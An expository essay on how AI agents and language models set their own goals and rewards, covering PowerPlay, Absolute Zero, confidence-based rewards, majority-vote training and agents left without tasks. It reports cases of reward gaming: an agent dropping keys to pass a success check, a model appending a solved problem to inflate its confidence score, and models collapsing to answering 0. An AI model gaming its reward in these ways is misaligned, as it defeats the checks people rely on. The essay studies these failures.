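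The agent now needs a way to check whether it has succeeded. The obvious check is whether every door that matches a key the agent currently holds is open. But an agent can pass this check by dropping all its keys, because no doors then match a key it holds. The agent would probably learn this shortcut quickly in training, since dropping two keys takes far fewer actions than walking to three doors.

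A better check fixes the list of doors when the agent sets the goal. Let $D$ be the doors whose colour matches a key the agent holds at that moment, and require $D$ to contain at least one door that is still shut. Then

$$R_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every door in } D \text{ is open in state } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the agent holds a red key and a blue key, and the building has two red doors, one blue door and one green door, all shut, then $D$ contains three doors, the two red ones and the blue one. Dropping the keys no longer helps, but the agent has to remember $D$, because the present state does not show which keys it held earlier. An agent that writes its own checks can make the same mistake as the designer of the cleaning robot, and there may be nobody else to notice.

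The agent must also decide whether this goal is worth practising. One selection rule in the survey by Colas and colleagues multiplies the agent's failure rate at a goal by the size of its recent change in performance:

$$v = (1 - \text{success rate}) \times |\text{learning progress}|$$

With some invented figures, the new goal wins easily:

| Goal | Success rate | Recent change | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
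| Pick up a key | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Open every door whose key I hold | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Open a door without its key | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule uses only the size of the change, so the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse. A newly composed goal has no record, so the agent has to try it a few times first or, as some of these systems do, borrow an estimate from a group of similar goals.

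Some of the goals the agent composes will be impossible. For example, a single red key cannot open both red doors if each key works only once. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that a language for goals makes it easy to define many such goals, and the agent has to avoid spending too much effort on them. The selection rule above gives a score of zero to any goal on which the agent never improves, so the agent moves on to other goals.

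Quite a lot in this example was new to the agent, but the designer supplied what it was made from:

| Part | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The rule that a key opens a door of its colour | The agent learned it by trying keys |
| The goal "open every door whose key I hold" | The agent composed it |
| The check for success | The agent assembled it from supplied terms |
| The goal language, including "every" and "hold" | The designer |
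| Sensors for colour, keys held and open doors | The designer |
| The selection rule | The designer |
| The algorithm that improves the policy | The designer |

If the language has two verbs, two quantifiers, four colours and three kinds of object, it allows 48 simple goals, and the designer could have listed them all. Colas and colleagues discuss a system whose goals are logical formulas built from relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". They hold that sampling from a bounded space defined in advance falls short of full autonomy, however large the space is. But once sentences can nest and combine without limit, no list of them can be complete, and it seems fair to say that the agent has escaped in the second sense, because the designer did not list its goals. Its sensors still limit the goals it can set, so this agent could never aim to open a door quietly, because it can't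 detect sound.

The third sense is different because the rule that chooses goals still serves a fixed measure, such as learning progress, novelty or intermediate difficulty. The last step of the loop updates how the agent samples goals according to that measure. The agent moves from picking up keys to opening doors because its success rates have changed, while $v$ is still the same formula. Handing the goal language over to a language model would greatly widen the choice of goals, but *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* acknowledges that the implementation or the prompt still constrains those goals. The implementation would constrain even the agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), which nobody prompts to propose tasks.

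### PowerPlay

The agent with the keys composes a goal first and finds out afterwards whether it can reach it. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposed searching for a goal and the ability to reach it together. His system has a solver, which can be any program or neural network that attempts tasks, and a search that generates candidates. Each candidate is a pair: a new task and a modified version of the solver. The system accepts the first pair it finds that meets three conditions:

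1. The present solver cannot solve the new task.
2. The modified solver can.
3. The modified solver can still solve every task accepted so far.

The modified solver then replaces the old one, and the search starts again. Suppose the solver can already open red doors. The task "open a red door" fails the first condition, and "open a door without its key" fails the second. A change that lets the solver open blue doors fails the third if it overwrites the ability to open red ones, and otherwise passes.

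The order of the search matters because the system accepts the first candidate program that succeeds. In one version, a program's share of the running time halves with each extra bit of its length, and the total time limit doubles whenever no program succeeds. With a limit of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program would run for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. The system therefore tends to choose the task that is quickest to invent, solve and verify. That may be an old task done with less time or memory, which Schmidhuber also counts as new.

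Checking every old task after each change would become slow, so the system can record which parts of the solver each task uses and retest only the tasks that a change could affect. Candidates that can be checked quickly are more likely to be chosen, which favours changes that leave most of the solver alone. As a result, the solver tends to divide into fairly independent parts.

The three conditions don't require a task to be interesting. Schmidhuber expects trivial tasks to run out, because a solver with limited storage must reuse its parts, and one that generalises can soon do most trivial tasks without further learning. He concedes that the search is greedy, and that a long supply of easy tasks could keep it from hard ones, at least for a while. The older curiosity systems he describes at least aimed to maximise learning progress over the long run.

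*First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) tested the idea on two small problems. In one, a network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. Each new task was to reverse the label of some point while keeping all the labels learned so far. The system also spent about half its search time simplifying the network. At first, a straight line separated the two labels, but the boundary grew steadily more complicated as the self-set tasks accumulated. No one had specified what shape it should take. However, the labels did not stand for anything, so the network's improvement at classifying points taught it nothing about any subject.

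The other experiment used a network that moved an 81-pixel-wide window over a photograph of Lugano. The window was sharp in the middle and blurred at the edges, and the network could move it in four directions, by 1 to 81 pixels at a time. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system invented 67 new sequences of movements and could still repeat each one.

Each of its tasks, however, was a list of numbers fed to the network, which solved the task by halting in a particular internal state. The system saved whatever state the network reached when it first halted on the new numbers, apparently without fixing a target in advance, and later versions of the network had to reproduce that state. This is like throwing a dart, drawing a target around it, and then practising hitting that target. An agent can build up skills this way, but the process is quite different from wanting a door open and working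 out how to open it.

In theory, PowerPlay has the strongest claim of these methods to escape in the second sense. Its permitted tasks can include every task a computer program can describe, so the designer doesn't even have to choose a subject. In the experiments, Srivastava and colleagues used a tiny part of that set, which they had to specify by hand.

PowerPlay comes closer to the third sense than the key-and-door agent does, but doesn't meet it. Schmidhuber suggests making successful candidate programs more likely in later searches, so that experience would change which tasks the system tries first. The solver could even read a description of PowerPlay's own objective, treat it as one more task, and propose the next pair itself. Both changes would alter how the system finds goals, but not the three conditions a goal has to meet. Schmidhuber writes that the system's behaviour depends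 on the search algorithm and on the permitted tasks, solvers and candidate programs, all of which the user defines.

A second variant of PowerPlay replaces the three conditions with a single score, which adds up the solver's size and the time it needs, then subtracts a reward for each solved task. It accepts any change that lowers the score by some minimum amount, so the solver may forget an old skill if it gains enough elsewhere. The designer has to decide how to weigh size against time and how much to reward solving something new.

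### Human games as programs

The goals that people invent are more detailed than a label for a point in a square. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They wanted a model that could represent goals this specific and also generate new ones.

The researchers began by collecting human goals. People recruited online explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture, and each made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The task took about 44 minutes on average. After exclusions, the researchers had 98 games, along with 382 recordings of people acting in the room.

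In one typical game, the player throws a ball against a wall and scores a point for catching or touching it on the way back. The researchers translated every game by hand into a small programming language they wrote for the purpose. They call a program in this language reward-producing because it reads a record of what the player did and returns a score. It is a goal-achievement function that can check for a sequence of events, such as the player holding the ball, the ball flying free, the ball touching the wall, and the player having it again. Colas and colleagues list goals that stretch over time as an open challenge, because most systems judge success from a single state. The check for the coloured doors had the same difficulty when it had to keep track of which keys the agent had held.

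The translated games suggest that people make new games largely from standard parts, with something unusual added. Players threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls. The researchers counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring the specific objects involved. The five most common structures accounted for nearly half of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once.

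To generate games, a computer needs some way to tell a good one from nonsense. Davidson and colleagues described each game by 89 features, such as its length, whether any condition was redundant, and whether anyone in the recordings had ever done what it asked. A fitness function adds up these features with learned weights:

$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \varphi(g)$$

Here $\varphi(g)$ is the list of features of game $g$, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each of the 98 human-made games by replacing a random piece of the program with a randomly generated one. Training then raised the scores of the human-made games above those of the roughly 100,000 damaged copies.

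An evolutionary search called MAP-Elites used this function to produce new games. It keeps an archive of 2,000 slots, each for a different combination of traits, such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game involves. At each step it picks a stored game, alters it at random, and puts the result in the matching slot if that slot is empty or holds a lower-scoring game. The search started from random programs, not from the human games. Of the 2,000 games it produced, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly 1,000 scored higher than the median human game.

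Those figures come from the function that the search was maximising, so the researchers also asked people to rate the games. A hundred evaluators did so without knowing where each game came from, giving 892 sets of ratings on seven scales. The games were a mix of human games, generated games in the same slot as a human game ("matched"), and generated games in slots with no human game ("unmatched").

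| Difference in ratings | Human-like | Fun to play | Easy to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real minus matched | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Real minus unmatched | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

The differences are estimates from a statistical model that allows for variation among raters and games. Those in the top row are well within the margin of error, while those in the bottom row exceed it. Davidson and colleagues describe the matched games as indistinguishable from human ones. That claim is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the raters agreed with one another rather poorly and the test could have missed a small difference. A separate analysis found that the matched games were not just copies of the real games, since what players had to do in them differed substantially.

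The unmatched games matter more for the question of new goals. The 98 human games fill only 47 of the 2,000 slots, so nearly everything the generator makes is unmatched, and these games get lower ratings. In one, the player throws golf balls into a bin and stacks blocks, but loses four points for every ball that lands in the bin. Each part makes sense alone, but together they do not form a coherent game. Games with higher fitness were also rated less creative, probably because the fitness function favours games typical of the collection.

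The method passes the second test because nobody listed the generated games in advance, though the researchers built its language and features by hand for one room. For the third sense, it differs from PowerPlay in that the rule that ranks goals is partly learned. But the rule's weights were learned from other people's games, and the researchers fixed them before the search began. The generator also never plays the games it invents, so it has no experience that could change its ranking. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding curiosity, empowerment or learning progress to the fitness function, and giving the goals to agents that would pursue them. That would make the generated goals part of an autotelic agent's loop, but a designer would choose the extra terms.

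### Choosing goals by expected surprise

None of this explains how an agent should choose among several goals. Gershman treats that choice as a second decision problem above the ordinary one. In the lower problem, the agent pursues a goal state $g$, with a reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere. The value of a state, $V_g(s)$, is the expected discounted reward from that state under the agent's current policy. In the upper problem, each action is the choice of a goal, and the state includes facts about the agent itself, such as what it currently expects. Gershman calls what the agent maximises in the upper problem a subjective function, because its value can differ between two agents that are in the same place but have different expectations.

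Technically, any subjective function would do, and an agent could have one that made it count tiles forever. Gershman proposes five criteria for a good one:

1. The agent should cover many goals and not cycle among a few.
2. It should expand its coverage efficiently, which means preferring goals it can achieve and moving on briskly afterwards.
3. The function should reuse calculations that the agent already makes for ordinary learning.
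4. It should be hard to game by self-deception, such as deciding that every state is infinitely rewarding.
5. It should not depend on awkward choices about what counts as part of the state, such as whether to include hunger.

Value itself fails the first criterion. An agent that chose goals by value would take the nearest easy one again and again. Gershman's alternative is the expected prediction error. It adds up the temporal difference errors $\delta_t$ that the agent can expect in pursuing a goal, discounted in the same way as rewards:

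$$U_g(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \delta_t\right]$$

The sum simplifies a great deal. Here are its first three terms written out, with $\hat V$ for the agent's estimate of the value and without the subscript $g$:

$$\begin{aligned} \delta_0 &= R(s_0) + \gamma \hat V(s_1) - \hat V(s_0) \\ \gamma \delta_1 &= \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 \hat V(s_2) - \gamma \hat V(s_1) \\ \gamma^2 \delta_2 &= \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \gamma^3 \hat V(s_3) - \gamma^2 \hat V(s_2) \end{aligned}$$

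The $\gamma \hat V(s_1)$ in the first line cancels the one in the second, and $\gamma^2 \hat V(s_2)$ cancels in the same way. After $T$ steps, all that remains is the discounted rewards, minus the estimate at the start, plus a leftover term:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \delta_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t) - \hat V(s_0) + \gamma^T \hat V(s_T)$$

If the estimates are bounded, the leftover term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, because $\gamma$ is less than 1. The expected sum of discounted rewards is $V$ by definition, so

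$$U_g(s_0) = V_g(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0)$$

The cancellation also requires $\hat V$ to stay fixed, or nearly fixed, while the agent adds up the errors. If the estimate for $s_1$ changed between the first step and the second, the two terms would no longer match.

In words, the agent prefers goals that will go better than it currently expects. Take three goals:

| Goal | Value $V$ | Estimate $\hat V$ | $U = V - \hat V$ |
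|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chose goals by value would pick A, which it has already mastered. One that chooses by expected prediction error picks B. As it pursues B, its estimate rises towards 0.6, $U$ falls to zero, and the agent no longer favours that goal. C might be impossible, or the agent might be able to master it after long practice. The measure is 0 in both cases, because it depends on what the agent can achieve with its current policy.

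An agent may still want to do some things that it does well. Gershman therefore allows a mixture of value and expected prediction error, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha V + (1-\alpha) U = V - (1-\alpha)\hat V$$

Goal A now scores $0.9 - 0.9(1-\alpha) = 0.9\alpha$, and B scores $0.6 - 0.2(1-\alpha) = 0.4 + 0.2\alpha$. A overtakes B when $0.7\alpha > 0.4$, or once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.57. After the agent's estimate for B has risen to 0.6, B scores only $0.6\alpha$, and A wins for any $\alpha$ above zero. So even a small weight on value makes the agent return to the highest-valued goal it knows whenever no goal's value exceeds its estimate, which is the repetition that the measure was meant to prevent. Gershman accepts that such an agent would end up maximising value. He expects it to keep finding goals that it does not yet know how to achieve, but whether it does presumably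 depends on how rich its world is.

Unlike learning progress and rewards for the size of an error, this measure keeps the error's sign. A goal with a value of 0.3 and an estimate of 0.7 scores −0.4, so the agent avoids it, whereas an agent rewarded for errors of any kind would seek it out. Gershman sees this as an advantage because the agent spends less time on goals that turn out worse than it estimated. But an agent that overrates a goal then has a reason to avoid it, so it may never correct its estimate.

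Gershman argues that expected prediction error widens coverage because finished goals lose their appeal, and that it is efficient because goals that are too easy or too hard give no positive error. It also reuses errors that the agent already computes. An agent that made every state rewarding would soon expect those rewards, and the errors would vanish. If it slowed its own learning to keep the errors large, it would lose value, which counts against doing so in the mixed version. Gershman asserts that the measure also meets the last of the five criteria, but he offers little argument for this claim.

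A more practical difficulty is that the agent has only the estimate $\hat V$, not the true value $V$. If it could work out that B was really worth 0.6, it would correct its estimate, and the difference would disappear. Gershman recognises that the agent has to anticipate which goals will surprise it. One way would be to train a separate predictor of the errors, much as an algorithm he cites does for single actions. That predictor would have to use information that the value estimate did not yet reflect. He says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and the paper reports no simulations of it.

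In the second sense, a Gershman agent escapes about as far as its sensors allow. Any state it can represent may become a goal, even if the designer never picked it out. But it cannot compose a goal such as "every door whose key I hold" unless someone extends the reward beyond single states. Gershman considers that extension straightforward in at least some cases. In the third sense, the agent does not escape. Learning changes $\hat V$, and therefore which goal the agent chooses, but it does not change the weight $\alpha$ or the rule that subtracts $\hat V$ from $V$. Gershman notes that the two levels can be rewritten as one ordinary decision problem with a larger state. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes systems meant to improve the mechanisms that produce novelty as well as their products, which is closer to escape in the third sense.

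## What happens when language models set their own tasks and rewards?

The agent with the coloured keys could compose goals only from the few words its designer gave it, whereas a language model starts with a whole language. It first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, assigning a probability to every possible continuation. Engineers then often improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a rule gives each answer a reward, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The model also writes goals by continuing text, so they tend to resemble goals people have written about. This makes it hard to tell whether the model came up with a goal or absorbed it from that writing.

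In mathematics and programming, people usually supply both the questions and the correct answers. Researchers have tried doing without each of them.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model invent programming problems and learn from solving them. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input, and the output, and the model has to work out whichever part it can't see. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the model might get the input 3 and have to predict the output, 7, or get the output 7 and have to find an input that produces it. In the third kind of problem, the model gets a description with some examples of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on examples it hasn't seen.

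For the first two kinds, a round of training goes like this:

1. The model reads a few problems it made earlier, along with an instruction to make a different one.
2. It writes a program and an input.
3. Python runs the program to get the output. The system rejects the program if it crashes, uses certain forbidden packages, or gives different outputs on two runs.
4. The model attempts the problem several times, and Python checks its answers.
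5. Training adjusts the model using one reward for proposing and another for solving.

A correct solution earns 1. The reward for proposing depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the proposer earns $1 - 2/8 = 0.75$. It earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The proposer earns the most, 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once in 8 attempts, although Zhao and colleagues write that moderately difficult problems earn the most.

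They also describe the proposer as maximising learning progress, but the reward formula doesn't include a comparison of the solver's ability before and after practice. Suppose a program scrambles its input with a long series of multiplications and returns one of four digits. It passes the checks because it always gives the same output for the same input. If the solver can't follow the arithmetic and guesses, it will be right about a quarter of the time, and the proposer will receive an average reward of about 0.65 even if the solver never improves. This is much like the coin-flip screen, except that the randomness is in the solver's guesses.

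In practice the method worked well. These scores are averages across three programming and six mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder beat the best comparable model, which scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 examples selected by people. The coder's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it had trained only on programs. But self-set tasks did not always work better than human problems. A version that started from the ordinary Qwen model of the same size reached 46.8, below several models trained on human problems. Llama also scored slightly higher when trained on a human problem set, reaching 20.5.

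Learning to choose problems contributed surprisingly little. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the ordinary Qwen model improved from 39.8 to 45.4. Training the proposer too added 1.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from practising on problems with checked answers. Showing the proposer its earlier problems mattered more than training it, since the score fell by 3 points without them.

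Absolute Zero escapes in the second sense, at least within programming, because nobody listed the problems. The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Absolute Zero does not escape in the third sense, because the researchers chose Python as the verifier, the three kinds of problem, the prompts, the checks and both reward formulas, and training changes none of them. The researchers suggest that a later version could learn how to turn a proposal into a problem.

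The "zero" in the name also does not count the text the model learned from before this training began. In one passage, the Llama version wrote that it aimed to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". Neither reward has anything to do with humans, so the idea probably came from the text Llama was first trained on.

### Confidence as a reward

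It is harder to do without the answers, because training then needs some other way to separate good attempts from bad ones. A different group, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's own confidence. Their method, Intuitor, rewards an answer for its self-certainty, which measures how far the model's predictions are from treating every next word as equally likely:

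$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|} \log\big(|V|\; p_i(j)\big)$$

Here $|o|$ is the length of the answer in tokens (words or parts of words), $|V|$ is the number of tokens the model can choose from, and $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$ at position $i$. If there were only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would score 1.61. The score is the same whichever token is more probable, and the formula does not use the correct answer.

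The researchers gave the model 7,500 problems from a collection of competition mathematics but withheld the solutions. For each problem the model wrote seven answers, and training favoured those with above-average self-certainty. For comparison, they trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on checked answers, and again on majority vote, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common one. The figures are percentages correct:

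| Reward | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Checked answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding the model for its own confidence worked almost as well in mathematics as rewarding it for answers checked as correct, and clearly better on code, which it had not practised. A smaller model improved even more, from 0.2% to 71.1% on school mathematics. But before training it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the gain may just reflect learning to give a readable answer.

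The researchers also tested whether the model could inflate its score. When a frozen copy of the original model measured confidence, after about 100 updates the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answer. This raised its self-certainty, and its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scoring model was updated along with the model in training, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer prevents such exploitation.

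Later studies suggest that it only delays the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's confidence or agreement with itself. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and only the timing of the fall differed. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports that on two small models, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell to zero. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), Intuitor ended with the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of the methods compared.

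This can happen in programming tasks, for example. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found that under confidence rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 training steps, while the baseline's answers were still about 5,300 tokens long. Shorter answers scored higher on confidence however hard the problem was, so training removed the reasoning that hard problems need. The remaining text also became more repetitive.

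He and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to these rewards strengthening the model's existing preferences without adding knowledge. When the model's confident answers are usually right, training improves its performance for a while by making it give those answers more consistently, but the same process reinforces the errors of a model that is confidently wrong. They found that the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on how the reward was designed.

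A confidence reward is almost the reverse of a reward for prediction error, because the model earns the most reward when its own text is predictable. A model that always wrote the same sentence would score very well on self-certainty.

### Agreeing with oneself

Majority voting fails in a similar way. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15, and a model answers it eight times, giving 12 five times and 15 three times. Each 12 earns a reward of 1 and each 15 earns 0, so training makes 12 more likely. Once all eight answers are 12, the model gets full reward and the vote cannot correct the error.

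Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates this effect exactly for a question with two possible answers and three attempts. Let $p$ be the probability of the first answer. An attempt that gives the first answer loses the vote only if both other attempts give the second, so it wins with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. In the same way, an attempt that gives the second answer wins with probability $1-p^2$. The difference is $2p-1$, and the average push that training gives to the first answer is

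$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

With $p = 0.6$ the push is 0.048, and with $p = 0.4$ it is −0.048. Whichever answer starts ahead tends to get further ahead, even if it is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves the related result that maximising a reward for giving the model's most likely answer drives the probability of that answer to 1.

This explains how a model settles on a separate wrong answer to each question, but some models settle on the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward. On a question about preparing a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another, it found the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both answers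 earned the full reward because the model answered 0 on every attempt.

This looks like self-deception, although the model need not have believed the answer was 0. Majority voting fails Gershman's test of being hard to game by self-deception.

Ding argues that the single shared answer spreads because all the questions use the same network. A change that makes 0 more likely everywhere can draw reward from every question at once, while a change that affects only the sugar question draws reward from that question alone. With more questions, each one takes longer to settle on its own answer, so a shared bias has more time to grow. In Ding's model, the collapse begins at roughly this number of questions:

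$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

$\delta$ is the size of the initial random bias, $\lambda$ is how strongly a shared change affects each answer, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less sure of its answers. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. This would explain a puzzling result from He and colleagues, who found that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more.

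Ding's simulations match the formula well. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. But the theory's predictions for individual runs of that network were right no more often than predicting collapse every time.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two safeguards. One rewards agreement across reworded questions, and the other steps in when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. Both reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In separate work, He and colleagues got steadier improvement from a reward that takes advantage of tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, though they call this evidence preliminary. They also found that training on an intrinsic reward can be safe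 and useful on small sets of problems.

Absolute Zero has an independent check of this kind because Python, not the model, calculates the output. Present evidence suggests that removing human questions is safer than removing the outside check on a language model's answers. Rewards based on confidence or majority vote replace the answer key with another fixed formula, which the model can satisfy without solving anything.

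### Agents with no task

The computer scientist Stefan Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed both the task and the reward. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. Each run had ten cycles, and the note a model wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The models could act only by storing and retrieving memories and by sending messages to a human operator, who replied briefly but did not start conversations.

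Szeider sorted the runs into three kinds of behaviour:

| Model | Carried out projects | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one project, o3 started with how ants find food and designed a search algorithm with a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes. It wrote a program to test the algorithm but couldn't run it, so it traced the code by hand and listed four bugs. Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its stored notes instead, and then switched to predicting broader types of action. Opus wrote about whether its identity persisted between cycles, drawing on the Ship of Theseus, chaos theory and theories of consciousness.

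None of the models asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue past the end of its session.

The prompt makes it hard to conclude that the models would do any of this on their own. It stated that they had no external task and could do what they wanted, but it also described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that "must proactively choose what to explore", which is itself a vague task. The system also restarted the model after every response, so it had little opportunity to do nothing. The prompt's description of memories, cycles and an operator may have encouraged a model to write about its own existence. All 18 runs used this prompt, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the models' own tendencies.

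The operator had some influence too. The operator answered Gemini's question about its purpose by saying that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Opus wrote about finitude after the operator mentioned being mortal.

The consistency between runs is also less impressive because Szeider set the models' temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, between 0 and 0.2. With so little randomness, one would expect the same model and prompt to produce similar runs, although Grok's runs varied even at zero.

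The differences between models are more informative, because every model received the same prompt. Szeider attributes them to training. GPT-5 and o3 may have turned every run into a project because training had rewarded them for completing tasks. He thinks the models most plausibly wrote about themselves because they were trained on human text, and he does not claim that they are conscious.

The absence of a reward function during these runs doesn't mean the models had escaped one. Their weights stayed fixed, so they were still acting on policies shaped by earlier training, including any reward used in it.

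### Sampling is not curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to call o3's work on ants curious. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper, so it partly defends his older definition of curiosity. It argues that a language model in use has a fixed rule for turning a text into probabilities for the next token. Raising the temperature, generating many answers or searching through branches of reasoning changes which outputs come out of that rule, and retrieving documents changes what goes in. None of these changes the rule itself, so the model produces varied text without learning how the world works.

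They set four requirements for a curious agent and suggest a test for each:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | Compare its predictions with what happens |
| It improves those predictions from what it observes during the task | See whether its errors fall more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
| It chooses actions for what it expects to learn from them | Offer it equally useful actions, and see whether it prefers the more informative one |
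| It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context | Clear the context, and see whether its predictions are still accurate |

Context here means the text the model can currently read. In the third test, the preference should also disappear when the experimenter removes the reward for learning. In the fourth, the improvement should disappear when the experimenter wipes the agent's long-term store.

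Their example compares two agents investigating a new material. One writes many hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next one. Both try many things, but only the second meets the requirements.

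By this standard, several "curiosity" rewards for language models measure the wrong thing. The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* includes a bonus for text to which the model assigns low probability. This encourages varied reasoning, but the bonus depends on the model's own output, not on how an environment responds. A memory of learned skills doesn't meet the standard either. Amayuelas and colleagues discuss Voyager, an agent that builds a library of programs for skills it has learned. Voyager has no component that scores its predictions about the world, so it cannot choose actions to improve them.

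The most serious objection concerns in-context learning, in which a model's predictions improve as it reads more examples, without any change to its weights. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that it could meet the first two requirements. But the model does not choose its actions in order to predict better, and the improvement disappears when the examples leave its context. They leave open whether some models do more than this internally. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, they conclude only that researchers have not demonstrated curiosity.

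Their reply about reinforcement learning is less convincing. They argue that training changes the weights between episodes, not during them, so a trained model doesn't revise its predictions in response to what it has just observed. That is true of most models in use, but Absolute Zero comes close to meeting the four requirements during training. The model predicts what programs will output, running them in Python corrects its errors, the proposer gets a higher reward for problems on which the solver often fails, and the improvement is stored in the weights. It mainly lacks a reward for expected improvement, since a low success rate is only a rough substitute. Whether Absolute Zero counts as curious therefore depends largely on whether a whole training run can count as one investigation.

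Some systems already meet most of the requirements. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary sentences and revises them as it acts, and it gets no reward for any outside task. It did best when rewarded for prediction error. A version rewarded for learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis to be true before and after an experiment on real data, and favours lines of inquiry that change this rating most.

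Amayuelas and colleagues add a fifth requirement for open-ended curiosity, that the agent must choose what to investigate. None of the systems they discuss fully meets it. AutoDiscovery comes closest because it picks its own questions, but people supply the datasets. An agent could meet this requirement and still rank its questions by a fixed measure of surprise. They also suggest that an agent might propose its own fitness function, the measure it uses to judge its results. That could count as escape in the third sense if the agent's learning then changed how it chose its goals.

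## What can simulated environments show about self-set goals?

Almost every agent described so far learned inside software, whether a video game, a building full of coloured doors or a Python interpreter. Simulation lets a researcher remove every task reward, run the same agent ten times, and compare it with a copy that differs in only one respect. But a simulated world is usually finite, its author chooses much more than the reward, and nothing that happens in it matters to the agent unless somebody writes code to make it matter. This limits what an experiment can prove about an agent's freedom to set goals.

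### A world that runs out

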